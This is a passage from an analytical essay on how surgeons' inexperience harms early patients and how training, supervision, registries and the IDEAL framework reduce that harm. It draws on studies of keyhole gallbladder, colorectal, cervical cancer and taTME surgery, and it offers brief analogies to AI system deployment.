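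Adjusted for differences between cases, the estimated time for the 40th case was 143 minutes at the fastest hospital and 305 at the slowest. By the 50th case, the fastest hospital's time had fallen to 132 minutes, compared with an average of 220. That hospital had been slower than average for its first seven cases, so early results would have been a poor guide to which team would learn best.

The surgeon at the fast hospital, a community hospital, picked a team whose members had worked well together before. They discussed the procedure across departments before the first operation, and those who had attended the training performed the first 15 cases together. One of the slowest hospitals, a famous academic one, chose staff largely by who was available. Only three of the four trained team members were present for the first operation, nobody met to discuss cases in advance, and the surgeon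 said, "I try to do something new on every case."

*Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (Edmondson, 2003) examined 16 heart surgery teams learning a new technology. It found that teams tended to adopt the technology more successfully when their leaders coached them and made it easy to speak up. The best leaders explained why the change mattered and played down differences in status. This makes sense because the procedure gave the surgeon's assistants larger roles, and a surgeon who discourages questions will hear less about what is going wrong.

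Speed is a weaker measure than injuries or deaths, and good teamwork may have reflected some other advantage. But the study is still evidence against measuring experience by counting cases. Pisano and colleagues argue that an organisation can outperform more experienced rivals if it makes better use of its chances to learn. For premise 5, this means a developer with fewer users does not necessarily learn less than its competitors.

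### What a surgeon's first fifty patients pay

With Moore and Bennett's estimates, we can roughly calculate how many people are harmed while surgeons learn. Suppose a surgeon's risk of injuring a bile duct falls by the same proportion with each operation, from 1.7 percent at the first to 0.17 percent at the fiftieth, and then stays there. Up to the fiftieth, the risk at operation number *n* is

1.7% × 10^(−(*n* − 1)/49).

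If 100 surgeons take up the operation, their first 5,000 patients will suffer about 33.5 injuries. Practised surgeons would have caused 8.5 in the same patients, so inexperience causes 25 extra injuries, or one for every four surgeons. About 12 of the 25 happen to patients among their surgeon's first ten, and 23 to patients among the first 30. A cruder check uses the Southern Surgeons Club's own total. If 90 percent of its 15 injuries came from early operations, that is again about one for every four surgeons. The Belgian rates imply nearly twice as many.

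The earliest patients bear all of this extra harm. If open surgery carried a 0.2 percent risk of this injury, each surgeon's first 46 keyhole patients would have been less likely to suffer it had they chosen open surgery. They did get some of the advantages of keyhole surgery, which later trials found less harmful overall, but the practice they gave their surgeons mainly benefited other people.

A surgeon breaks even when keyhole surgery has prevented as much harm as learning it has caused. Suppose that, apart from the extra injuries during learning, keyhole surgery spares one patient in 1,000 a complication as serious as a bile duct injury. A surgeon whose learning causes a quarter of an extra injury on average breaks even at the 250th operation, or at the 475th using the Belgian rates. If keyhole surgery spares one patient in 200, the same surgeon breaks even at the 50th. A surgeon who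 stops after ten operations has caused about half of the extra harm and never treats the patients whose benefit would have offset it.

### More surgeons, less practice each

Nearly all these studies support the claim that experience helps, but they do not show that a technology becomes safer more quickly when more people adopt it early. A recent study of gallbladder surgery illustrates why it might not.

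Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, used claims from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, to follow surgeons who removed gallbladders with a robot between 2010 and 2019. Critics of earlier research had suggested that injuries were more common with the robot only because surgeons were still learning to use it. The study found that injuries became rarer with experience, but that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. Of the 4,443 surgeons, 87 percent performed fewer than ten.

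Robotic gallbladder surgery grew more than thirtyfold in about a decade, so the profession gained experience quickly, but most individual surgeons did not. Some used gallbladder removal, a familiar operation, to practise for harder robotic ones. Sheetz and colleagues question whether further growth is worth the harm, because patients already had a safer alternative. The estimate of 300 to 450 operations is uncertain because so few surgeons did hundreds of them, but surgeons who stopped before ten would not have completed even a much shorter learning curve.

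Under the formula from the previous example, 100 surgeons who each operate on ten patients cause about 12 extra injuries among those 1,000 patients, while ten surgeons who each operate on 100 cause 2.5. The first arrangement causes nearly five times as much extra harm for the same number of operations, and it leaves nobody fully trained.

Rapid adoption may teach the profession more about rare complications, because 100 surgeons will encounter a wider range of problems than ten, but only if someone collects the results. In Moore and Bennett's study, 13 surgeons caused all 15 injuries, so the other 42 could not have learned about the danger from injuries of their own. The American valve registry solves this problem by requiring every hospital to report.

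Pooling results also reduces the number of patients needed to discover a problem. If 1,000 surgeons each perform their first keyhole gallbladder operation, Moore and Bennett's estimate implies about 17 bile duct injuries, compared with at most two in 1,000 open operations. Anyone who collected those results would see that beginners' keyhole operations were more dangerous than open surgery.

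## How surgeons gain experience with fewer patients at risk

A surgeon's first patients suffer most of the extra harm caused by inexperience, but surgeons can gain some of their skill with less risk to patients. They can train on simulators, operate beside an expert, leave a new operation to a few hospitals until it works better, or learn from colleagues' mistakes. The better these methods work, the weaker premise 4 becomes.

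### Practising on a simulator

In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002) tested whether skill learned on a simulator carries over to real patients. They randomly divided 16 surgeons in training at Yale into two groups of eight. Both groups had the usual training, but one also practised on the simulator, steering a virtual instrument onto a ball inside a box. Four experienced surgeons had set the standard on the same exercise, and each trainee in the simulator group had to match it with both hands, twice in a row. This took three to eight sessions of about an hour.

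Each of the 16 trainees then operated on a patient's gallbladder alongside a senior surgeon who did not know which group the trainee was in. Two reviewers watched the videos and noted, minute by minute, whether the trainee had made any of eight defined errors. Trainees who had used the simulator averaged 1.19 errors per operation, while the others averaged 7.38.

The simulator probably prevented a smaller share of the harm. Nearly a third of the difference came from minutes in which the trainee made no progress. The reviewers also scored only the stage in which the surgeon frees the gallbladder from the liver. By then the surgeon has identified and cut the duct, so the trial couldn't show whether simulation prevents bile duct injuries. Many of those injuries happen because the surgeon misreads the anatomy, and Seymour and colleagues point out that surgeons also need to recognise anatomy,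 make decisions and plan alternatives.

A trial this small could not have detected a reduction in such injuries anyway. If 1.7 percent of beginners injure a bile duct in their first operation, as Moore and Bennett estimated, a trial would need about 2,700 beginners in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that simulation had halved the risk.

Later trials also found that simulators improve skill, but their results differ on which skills improve. *The impact of virtual reality simulation training on operative performance in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Humm, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 randomised trials. In one of them, 13 Swedish trainees performed their first complete gallbladder operations. Those who had trained on a simulator averaged 28.4 errors, while the others averaged 86.2, so the benefit extended beyond one stage of the operation.

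When Humm and colleagues pooled the trials, trainees who had used a simulator finished about eight minutes sooner than those with no extra training. They scored better on a general measure of surgical skill, but not on one designed for keyhole surgery, and they handled tissue no better. The simulators' lack of touch may be one reason, although the untrained group did better in a trial whose simulator did imitate touch. Many of the trials tested trainees on pigs or pig organs, and Humm and colleagues did not think the results showed a direct benefit in routine care.

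Simulating the exact operation doesn't necessarily improve every skill it requires. In *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance of live laparoscopic surgery* (Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues, 2021), 12 trainee urologists removed a pig's kidney, some after practising on a kidney simulator. Those who had practised worked more efficiently, but were not significantly faster or better at judging depth, using both hands or handling tissue.

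Simulation therefore seems to remove much of a beginner's clumsiness, though we don't know what share of serious injuries it prevents. It also depends on earlier experience, because someone has to know the operation well enough to build the simulator and set the standard. Similarly, an AI developer can test for a failure only after someone has thought of it.

### Learning beside an expert

In 2006, the body that issues treatment guidance in England recommended that hospitals offer keyhole surgery to all suitable patients with bowel cancer. Few surgeons could perform it, so the authorities waived the guidance and set up a national training programme, Lapco, which ran until 2013. Hanna, Mackenzie and colleagues (2020) describe its results in *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery Outcomes Improved After National Training Program (LAPCO) for Specialists*.

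The Lapco programme gave each learner, already a qualified bowel surgeon, an expert trainer who stood beside them in the operating theatre. After each operation, the two separately scored how much help the learner had needed with each of 13 tasks. When both thought the learner was ready to work alone, the learner could submit videos of two operations to two assessors who did not know whose they were. The programme encouraged this final test but did not require it.

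The 144 learners performed 1,782 supervised operations, and 0.5 percent of the patients died within 30 days. The complication rate did not fall as the learners gained experience, but they did get better at completing the operation by keyhole surgery. They had to switch to open surgery in 5.9 percent of cases at first and in 3 percent after about 12 operations.

Good teaching probably doesn't explain all of this. According to *National proficiency-gain curves for minimally invasive gastrointestinal cancer surgery* (2016), 1.8 percent of patients in England died after keyhole colon surgery even when their surgeon had done enough operations for the death rate to level off. Patients of supervised beginners died less often, which suggests that trainers took over at difficult moments or chose easier patients for them.

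Hanna and colleagues also compared the surgeons' results in the three years before and after training with those of surgeons outside the programme who did similar operations. Deaths within 30 days of keyhole surgery fell from 2.6 to 0.8 percent for patients of 108 Lapco surgeons, and from 2.1 to 1.9 percent for patients of the others. The Lapco figures are based on only 13 deaths before training and 16 after. The Lapco surgeons had chosen to apply, and they had also moved many patients from open to keyhole surgery, which changed the mix of patients having each kind of operation. When the comparison includes open operations, the difference between the two groups' improvements in death rates is no longer statistically significant.

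Supervision did not slow the spread of keyhole surgery. Lapco surgeons increased their use of it from 13 to 51 percent of these operations, while the other surgeons went from 16 to 33 percent. Romania later copied the programme, and *Increased Rate of MIS and Improved Outcomes in Colorectal Surgery* (2026) credits the Romanian version with speeding up national adoption by 30 to 35 percent.

Ni, Mackenzie and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Is the National Training Programme for Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery (LAPCO) Value for Money?* They compared Lapco learners with surgeons who taught themselves, up to the point where an average self-taught surgeon stopped improving. Major complications followed 14.3 percent of the Lapco learners' operations and 15.9 percent of the self-taught surgeons'. Lapco learners switched to open surgery in 5 percent of cases, and self-taught surgeons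 in 8.75 percent. Ni and colleagues valued the avoided complications at £8,662 each and £1.8 million in total, which implies about 208 fewer complications, or 1.4 per surgeon. Shorter hospital stays saved another £17 million, and the whole programme cost about £6 million.

Supervised surgeons also seem to need far fewer operations to reach competence. Lapco International, a training company founded by two of the programme's pioneers, puts the number at about 30 supervised operations, compared with up to 150 before the programme. Mackenzie also arrived at about 30 in a thesis, *Supervised training in laparoscopic colorectal surgery*. These figures suggest a reduction of up to 80 percent, but this is a rough estimate because the length of a learning curve depends so much on what is measured. The average Lapco surgeon performed only about 12 supervised operations.

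In the earlier gallbladder example, a self-taught surgeon causes about 56 percent of the extra bile duct injuries in the first 12 operations and 92 percent in the first 30. Expert supervision during those operations might therefore prevent the same share of the extra injuries, assuming the expert prevents every extra injury during that time without slowing the surgeon's learning.

Most of the evidence comes from surgeons who already had most of the skills they needed. In *Supervised training of laparoscopic colorectal cancer resections*, for example, the learners could already perform the open operation alone and only had to learn the keyhole method. *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in Resident Training* examines surgeons who were still in general training. Their supervised operations took 50 minutes longer than specialists' operations, and leaks from the rejoined bowel were not significantly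 more common. However, the trainees treated only 34 patients, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### When nobody is an expert yet

Lapco could draw on 65 trainers, who had built up their skill on earlier patients. The first surgeons to attempt an operation have no such help. *Learning curves in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (van Workum, Fransen and colleagues, 2018) describes how four expert European hospitals introduced a new keyhole operation to remove a diseased gullet. The hospitals met all the basic conditions that specialists had recommended for doing so safely. Even so, the join that the surgeons made inside the chest leaked in 28.9 percent of cases at first. It took an average of 119 operations to complete the learning curve, by which point the leak rate was well below 5 percent.

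Thirty-six patients, about a tenth of those treated during the learning period, had leaks that practised surgeons would have avoided. The hospitals had little reason to stop, because leaks had been at least as common with their previous technique. This shows a weakness in the common rule that a new method is acceptable if it is no worse than the old one. The rule protects patients from bad innovations, but it does nothing to reduce how many are harmed while surgeons learn.

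Van Workum and colleagues think only the leading experts in similar operations should pioneer new ones. A few pioneers can then teach everyone else. Suppose five of the 100 gallbladder surgeons learn alone and then supervise the other 95 for 30 operations each. If supervision again prevents all the extra injuries while it lasts, the total falls from 25 to about 3.3, of which the pioneers cause 1.25.

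This approach would delay the spread of keyhole surgery. Each pioneer would have to supervise 570 operations, which would take more than five years at two a week. New experts could shorten this by becoming trainers, but patients would still have to wait for keyhole surgery or travel to one of the few surgeons who offered it.

### Heart transplants after 1968

Heart surgeons concentrated their experience in this way almost by accident. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967, and Norman Shumway performed one at Stanford a month later. Other hospitals rushed to copy them. According to Medical Xpress (2017), 50 teams performed 150 transplants in 1968 and 1969, an average of three each, and all had poor results. Patients' bodies rejected the new hearts, and surgeons could not prevent this by getting better at sewing them in.

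By 1970 most hospitals that had been performing heart transplants had stopped, although nobody had formally ordered them to. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *50 Years of Heart Transplants* counts only 18 worldwide that year.

Shumway's team carried on, better prepared than most after a decade of experimenting on dogs. Stanford Medicine's *What happened next* explains that this work taught them how to perform the operation, how to preserve a donor heart in cold salt water, and something about dealing with rejection. They still had to learn how to manage rejection in people. Surgeons at first looked for signs of it in the heart's electrical activity, but by the time those appeared it was usually too late. Stanford Magazine reports that Shumway's team began taking tiny samples of heart muscle through a catheter, which gave an earlier warning and spared many patients strong drugs.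 Shumway later pioneered the use of cyclosporine, an anti-rejection drug that carried less risk of infection.

Between January 1968 and August 1976, the Stanford team transplanted hearts into 109 patients, which was fewer than the first wave of 50 teams had treated in two years. About 52 percent of the Stanford patients survived for at least a year, whereas most patients in the first wave had lived for weeks or months. Surgeons could only have learned some of what made this improvement possible by treating patients, but they did not need 50 hospitals to learn it.

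The pause probably saved few years of life directly, because the patients were already dying. Of 40 people whom Stanford accepted for a transplant but could not find a donor for, 38 died within six months. The pause mostly spared patients a painful operation with little chance of success. The pause would have done great harm if everyone had stopped, because later patients would have waited longer for a transplant that worked.

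Hospitals that waited could use Stanford's methods from their first patient. Columbia set up a transplant programme in 1971 but did not transplant a heart until 1977. Despite starting late, it built one of the largest programmes in the United States and has treated more than 2,500 patients.

This is one case, and nobody knows what 50 teams would have discovered if they had all continued. The benefit of concentrating operations in a few hospitals also depends on which ones continue. Pisano and colleagues found that hospitals gain different amounts from the same experience, and Stanford had unusual advantages in its animal research and federal funding. The other teams also knew that they should stop, because their patients died quickly and publicly. If rejection had taken ten years to kill patients, those teams might have kept doing transplants. A limited release of an AI system likewise gives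 little early warning when its harms are slow to appear.

### Learning from colleagues' failures

Surgeons can also learn from harm that has already happened to other surgeons' patients, which could keep them from repeating the mistake. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) looked for this effect in the records of 6,516 heart bypass operations. Over ten years, 71 surgeons in Massachusetts had performed these operations with a new technique that let them operate without stopping the heart. About 3 percent of the patients died in hospital.

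KC and colleagues estimated how a patient's risk of death changed with the earlier successes and failures of the surgeon and of other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's health, lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals, and improvements over time. Each of the surgeon's own successes lowered the odds of death by about 0.7 percent. Each death among the other surgeons' patients lowered the odds by about 3.5 percent, five times as much, while those surgeons' successes made no detectable difference.

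A surgeon's own failures had the opposite effect, and each one raised a later patient's odds of dying by about 19 percent. KC and colleagues suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, but blame other people's failures on the person, and so look harder for a lesson in them. Surgeons with more past successes did better. In one version of the model, a surgeon's own failures began to help only after about 276 successes, which is three times the number of operations the average surgeon in the study performed.

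The evidence for learning from colleagues is fairly weak. The effect was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual, and surgeons with more deaths may have treated patients who were sicker in ways the records didn't show. Researchers have also accused Gino of misconduct in other papers. She has maintained her innocence, and her lawyer called a project to trace the data behind all her joint papers "a witch hunt" (The Harvard Crimson, 2023). The accusations do not concern the surgical study, but they are another reason to repeat it.

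Surgeons may learn more from their mistakes if someone reviews those mistakes with them. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a small comparison of 16 trainees who each performed two gallbladder operations. Between operations, eight of them spent an hour with a coach reviewing a video of their first. They improved significantly in skill and speed compared with the eight who had no coaching session.

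Deaths at other hospitals had no detectable effect on the Massachusetts surgeons, who may not have heard about them. A surgeon can ask a colleague down the corridor what went wrong but may never learn of a death across town. KC and colleagues could not observe what surgeons knew about one another's cases, so they can't tell whether sharing reports between hospitals would have helped.

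## How surgery stages the evaluation of new operations

Surgeons can learn from one another's failures only if somebody notices them. Most patients seemed to do well after two recent cancer operations, and surgeons kept performing them for years before anyone noticed that too many of the cancers were coming back. IDEAL, the framework that many surgical researchers now recommend, is meant to detect such harm while few patients are exposed to it.

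### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

Many women with early cervical cancer have a radical hysterectomy, in which a surgeon removes the uterus, the cervix and some of the tissue around them. Surgeons traditionally did this through a large cut in the abdomen. Keyhole versions spread quickly only after 2005, when American regulators approved a surgical robot for gynaecology, according to *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard* (Salehi and Falconer, 2025). In *Survival after minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for early-stage cervical cancer*, Melamed, Margul and colleagues (2018) studied 2,461 American women who had the operation between 2010 and 2013 and found that half had keyhole surgery.

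The evidence at the time was encouraging. *Current Updates on Surgical Management of Patients with Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* describes studies, many from single hospitals, suggesting that keyhole surgery gave better results around the time of the operation without making the cancer more likely to return. Falconer (2020), in *The impact of surgical learning curve on survival*, writes that nearly every report before 2018 found the two methods equally good at controlling the cancer.

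*Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018) reported a randomised trial, known as LACC, that assigned 319 women to keyhole surgery and 312 to open surgery. An estimated 86.0 percent of the keyhole group were alive and free of cancer after 4.5 years, compared with 96.5 percent of the open group. After three years, 93.8 percent of the keyhole group and 99.0 percent of the open group were still alive. The trial stopped early, in 2017, because its safety committee was worried about the difference in deaths.

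Longer follow-up confirmed the harm. In the final count that Salehi and Falconer report, the cancer returned in 37 women in the keyhole group and 28 women died, compared with 11 recurrences and 10 deaths in the open group. The risk of death was about 2.7 times as high after keyhole surgery, whereas the first results had suggested six times. Keyhole surgery seems to have had no compensating benefit, since complications and quality of life were similar in the two groups.

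Melamed and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary American hospitals. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 9.1 percent of women died within four years of keyhole surgery, compared with 5.3 percent for open surgery. They also used a separate American cancer database to track women who had a radical hysterectomy by either method. Four-year survival was steady from 2000 to 2006, then fell by about 0.8 percent a year as keyhole surgery spread. This second comparison doesn't depend on which women had which operation, though something else could also have changed after 2006.

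Many surgeons blamed inexperience. To join LACC, a surgeon needed to have done only ten of these keyhole operations and to submit videos for review. *Learning Laparoscopic Radical Hysterectomy* describes one study in which surgeons needed 60 keyhole operations, but only 30 open ones, before an acceptable share of their patients were free of cancer after five years. Another study put the keyhole figure at 13, so we don't really know how inexperienced the LACC surgeons were.

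The best evidence for this explanation is *Increased Institutional Surgical Experience in Robot-Assisted Radical Hysterectomy*, which covers every Swedish woman who had the robotic operation for early cervical cancer at a specialist centre from late 2005 to mid-2017. Among those who did not need radiation and chemotherapy afterwards, the cancer returned in 9.3 percent of each hospital's first 50 patients and 3.6 percent of later ones. The later figure is almost the same as the 3.5 percent in LACC's open-surgery group, though that group also included women at higher risk.

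Critics also noted that all 34 recurrences in LACC's first report came from 14 of its 33 centres, but this is weak evidence that a few hospitals operated badly. If every centre had treated the same number of women and the recurrences had fallen at random, only about 21 centres would have had any. Some centres surely treated far more women than others, which would lower the expected number further.

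The operation itself may also be at fault. Salehi and Falconer point out that cancers of the bladder, rectum and womb lining are enclosed within an organ, whereas a surgeon who cuts the cervix away from the vagina can expose the tumour. Surgeons have also suspected the instrument many of them use to move the uterus during keyhole surgery. Falconer finds neither explanation convincing, because surgeons around the world do these steps so differently.

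Later studies have not settled whether keyhole surgery gives worse results. A review cited in *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* found that it did, even for small tumours, but the European study *SUCCOR 10 years* found no significant difference in survival after ten years. Three more randomised trials have a combined planned enrolment of about 2,770 women.

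Both explanations are probably partly right, because a beginner's mistakes may do more harm in an operation that exposes the tumour. Either way, the early patients would have been safer with open surgery. If the Swedish figures reflect learning alone, each hospital's first 50 patients had about three extra recurrences, and LACC found the operation no better than open surgery in other respects.

Surgeons did not discover this by operating more, because each of them saw too few recurrences. The average LACC centre treated about ten women by keyhole surgery. At the trial's final rates, it would have seen about one recurrence among them, compared with a third of one after open surgery, and no surgeon could have told that difference from chance. A researcher would need to follow about 720 women in each group for four years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in deaths that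 Melamed and colleagues found.

A simple comparison of results would also have made keyhole surgery look better than it was, because the American women who had it tended to be wealthier and to have smaller, less aggressive tumours. Over four years, 1,225 women in that study had keyhole surgery, nearly four times as many as in LACC. Surgeons learned little about survival from these operations until researchers collected the records and adjusted for the differences in patients' wealth and tumours.

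### Norway's halt to an operation for rectal cancer

Surgeons treat rectal cancer by removing the rectum and the fatty tissue around it. This is difficult to do by keyhole surgery in a narrow pelvis, so around 2010 surgeons developed transanal total mesorectal excision (taTME), in which they work partly through the anus. They hoped to remove tumours more cleanly and spare more patients a permanent colostomy bag. *Maintaining patient safety with new surgical and invasive methods*, a report by Norway's healthcare investigators, Ukom, says that seven Norwegian hospitals took up taTME from 2014 and used it on 157 patients.

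In April 2018, the Norwegian Radium Hospital in Oslo reported that cancers were returning early and in an unusual pattern after transanal total mesorectal excision (taTME). In *Norwegian moratorium on transanal total mesorectal excision*, Larsen, Pfeffer and Kørner describe tumours growing rapidly in several parts of the pelvis at once, typically 11 months after the operation. A quick survey of about 110 patients found at least ten such recurrences, or 9.5 percent, compared with 3.4 percent after the standard operation over the same period. That autumn, Norwegian surgeons agreed to stop using taTME.

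A later national audit, *Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer has been suspended in Norway* (2019), estimated that the risk of recurrence was 6.7 times as high for taTME patients as for comparable patients in the national registry. *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery* reports that the rejoined bowel also leaked in 8.4 percent of taTME patients, compared with 4.5 percent of others.

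The auditors blamed the operation, arguing that a learning curve could not explain the results because several recurrences came late in hospitals' series of patients. Van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation*. The four busiest Norwegian hospitals had averaged only 9.5 of these operations a year, so even their later patients may have had surgeons who were still learning.

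Van Oostendorp and colleagues had Dutch evidence for this view. Across the four Dutch hospitals with the most experience of taTME, the cancer returned in six of the 40 patients who were among their hospital's first ten, or 15 percent. The rate fell to 4.2 percent in each hospital's next 30 patients and 3.8 percent after that. Forty patients is a small sample, but the rate was also high, at 10 percent, among the first ten patients at each of 12 Dutch hospitals.

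An experienced trainer had assisted with the first five operations at each of those 12 hospitals. Four recurrences followed the 60 supervised operations and eight followed the next 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This much supervision did not prevent all the harm, and van Oostendorp and colleagues concluded that trainers should stay for more than ten operations, until independent assessors judge the surgeon competent.

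Other studies suggest that taTME is not always as dangerous as it was in Norway. *Association of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision With Local Recurrence of Rectal Cancer* found a recurrence rate of 3.6 percent among 608 patients after 27 months. Inexperience therefore seems a better explanation for the Norwegian results than for those of cervical cancer surgery.

But the design of the operation may have made inexperience more dangerous. In the older operations, the surgeon staples the rectum shut below the tumour. In taTME, the surgeon closes it from inside with a stitch, then cuts through the rectal wall while gas holds the space open. If the stitch leaks, the gas may scatter cancer cells around the pelvis. This remains a hypothesis, but it would explain why the cancers returned in several places at once.

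Surgeons also used the wrong measure. Most studies of taTME had judged it by the tissue removed, which pathologists can examine within days. In the Dutch hospitals, pathologists rated 89 percent of these specimens complete and none incomplete, yet the cancer returned in one patient in ten. Pathologists cannot tell from a specimen whether cells have spilled into the patient.

The harm from taTME was hard to see until the hospitals' results were combined. The four busiest Norwegian hospitals averaged 38 taTME patients each. At the standard operation's recurrence rate, that many patients would have about 1.3 recurrences on average, and three or more by chance about one time in seven. Across the whole survey of about 110 patients, ten or more recurrences would happen by chance only about once in 200 times.

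The Radium Hospital could see it because Norway sends patients with recurrent rectal cancer to one hospital in each of its four regions. The official registry could not have revealed the problem because it had no box for recording taTME, so investigators had to collect the data from each hospital.

Norway still stopped the operation after 157 patients, far sooner than surgeons recognised the danger of keyhole surgery for cervical cancer. The recurrences came quickly and looked unusual, and a few specialists saw many of them. A slower harm that resembled ordinary recurrence would probably have gone unnoticed for much longer.

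### The stages of IDEAL

Larsen and colleagues point out that new operations are largely unregulated, so randomised trials of them depend on surgeons' willingness to take part. In *Progress in clinical research in surgery and IDEAL*, McCulloch, Feinberg and colleagues recall that *The Lancet* published a commentary in the 1990s comparing surgical research to comic opera. Angry surgeons replied that randomised trials often didn't suit operations, and researchers who investigated found they were partly right. Meetings at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009 led to the IDEAL framework, named after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study.

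Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019) set out the current version of the IDEAL framework in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation*. They call preclinical work "Pre-IDEAL", although other researchers often call it stage 0.

| Stage | Question | Who takes part | What they record | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Preclinical | Does it work as intended outside a patient? | Engineers, scientists and surgeons, but no patients | Tests on materials, simulators, animals and dead bodies | Completion of every feasible study that could reveal an avoidable risk to the first patient |
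| 1: Idea | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | One surgeon or a small team; fewer than ten carefully chosen patients | Full technical details, all harms, and patients who refused or were unsuitable | Technical success, apparent safety and a sign of possible benefit |
| 2a: Development | Is the operation stable enough for others to copy? | A few surgeons, usually in one hospital; a few tens of patients | Every case in order, with each change in technique and the reason for it | No further major changes planned |
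| 2b: Exploration | Have surgeons resolved the problems that could spoil a randomised trial? | Many surgeons in several hospitals; often more than 100 patients | Short-term results, learning curves and differences in technique | Agreement on the operation, the surgeons' skill, the patients and the main outcome, and willingness to randomise |
| 3: Assessment | How does it compare with current practice? | Many trained surgeons and many patients | Outcomes that matter to patients, in randomised groups if possible | Valid evidence of relative benefit, and a list of late or rare harms to watch for |
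| 4: Long-term study | Do rare or late harms appear, or does use change? | All eligible surgeons and patients | Registry data on results, harms and reasons for operating | No further stage; monitoring continues |

Surgeons have little incentive to report a first attempt that goes badly. Hirst and colleagues want them to register every first use of an operation in a person, including failures, so that nobody repeats a harmful mistake. Because reporting failures could expose surgeons to legal action, Hirst and colleagues suggest protections like those for transport accident investigations.

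A report on robotic removal of the gullet shows how stage 2a works. The two surgeons who developed the operation listed every patient in order from the first, with each one's blood loss, operating time, length of stay and complications. They marked each change in technique or patient selection and explained why they had made it. If complications fell after a certain case, a reader could check whether the surgeons had recently changed a step or begun to refuse difficult patients, causes that a simple learning curve does not separate.

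Surgeons can also learn in stage 2b that the trial they are planning would measure the wrong outcome. Hirst and colleagues describe a study in which women with fibroids at 20 hospitals chose between two operations and a treatment with focused ultrasound. Complications and early recovery differed so much between the treatments that surgeons could not have been neutral in a trial of those outcomes. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial would have needed a very large number of women to find a difference. Researchers could still usefully run a trial comparing how often the fibroids came back.

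The original IDEAL framework introduced registries only at stage 4. Registries are good at finding harms that appear late or rarely, as with metal-on-metal hip replacements, and at showing when surgeons start using an operation on kinds of patients it hasn't been tested on. The 2019 revision recommends registries from the first patient, which lets surgeons in different hospitals pool what they learn. A taTME registry that tracked recurrences from 2014 might have revealed the problem well before 2018.

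Hirst and colleagues also added ethical guidance for every stage. At stage 2a, for example, surgeons should tell patients that nobody can yet reliably estimate the risks. An independent group should monitor results from that stage onward, especially if the operation is dangerous. In Norway, most of the 157 taTME patients were told only orally that the method was still under development.

The small early stages of IDEAL can catch large harms, but surgeons still need a proper comparison to find moderate ones. About 100 patients, a typical number for stage 2b, were enough to reveal the problem with taTME once someone combined their results and waited for recurrences. Detecting the harm from keyhole hysterectomy would have taken more patients because the difference was smaller relative to normal variation. The best evidence for it came from a trial of 631 women.

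### When to run the trial

IDEAL doesn't require surgeons to randomise from the first patient, for two reasons. While they are still changing the operation, a trial could end up testing a version that nobody uses any more. And if they are still learning it, the trial compares beginners at the new operation with experts at the old one.

The Dutch results for taTME show how much the timing of a trial matters. A trial of each experienced hospital's first ten patients would have shown a recurrence rate of about 15 percent and probably led to the operation's rejection, while one that began with the 41st patient would have shown a rate of 3.8 percent and probably led to its approval. The first figure is a better guide to results while an operation is spreading, and the second to results once surgeons have mastered it. A health service deciding whether to adopt an operation needs both, and a trial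 held after surgeons have learned it will leave out the patients harmed while they were learning. This is a good reason to measure learning curves at stage 2b.

Delaying a trial is also risky, because surgeons may make up their minds before it starts. Salehi and Falconer describe a narrow window in which surgeons are competent at the new operation but don't yet regard it as standard, and haven't lost their skill at the old one. Patients form opinions too. According to The Cancer Letter's *Ramirez*, many women referred to Ramirez's hospital for the LACC trial asked for keyhole surgery because their own doctors had said it was better.

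Critics said that LACC's surgeons had too little practice, and the trial still came too late to prevent wide use of keyhole surgery. It planned to recruit women for four and a half years but was still recruiting after nine, with each centre enrolling an average of about two a year. Meanwhile, surgeons moved from ordinary keyhole surgery to robots, but only 16 percent of the trial's keyhole operations were robotic. Defenders of robotic surgery could therefore say that LACC had mostly tested a different technique.

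Requiring 60 earlier operations per surgeon would have addressed the first criticism but made the second problem worse. A surgeon who does one of these operations a month would take five years to qualify, and would perform an operation of unknown safety on 60 women in that time. Limiting a trial to fully trained surgeons therefore means accepting a lot of untested use first.

Hirst and colleagues recommend starting the trial soon after the operation is stable and before many surgeons have adopted it. Salehi and Falconer add that hospitals taking part in a trial should not offer the new operation outside it. Patients who want the new operation then have a reason to join, and surgeons can gain experience without making the operation routine. Researchers can also run a trial within an existing registry, which makes patients easier to find.

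Neither remedy makes the harm appear sooner. Even on schedule, LACC would have taken nine years, half of them spent following patients to see whose cancer returned. Safety monitors can stop a trial sooner if the results are bad enough, as they did in LACC.

LACC did at least change practice. *Controversies and Advances* cites a study of several hospitals in which keyhole surgery's share of these operations fell from 65 to 30 percent after the trial. A convincing trial could still reverse a decade of practice, even though many surgeons resisted and some of their criticisms were reasonable.

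A trial also needs a sensible standard for success. LACC was designed to show that keyhole surgery was no more than 7.2 percentage points worse than open surgery in the share of women alive and free of cancer at 4.5 years. Researchers often use such a margin when they expect the new operation to have other advantages. Salehi and Falconer warn that, in theory, a series of trials like this could let survival get gradually worse. Suppose 90 percent of patients do well after the current operation. After two successive replacements, each 7 points worse than the operation before it, only 76 percent would do well, even though each replacement had passed its trial.

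### What IDEAL has changed

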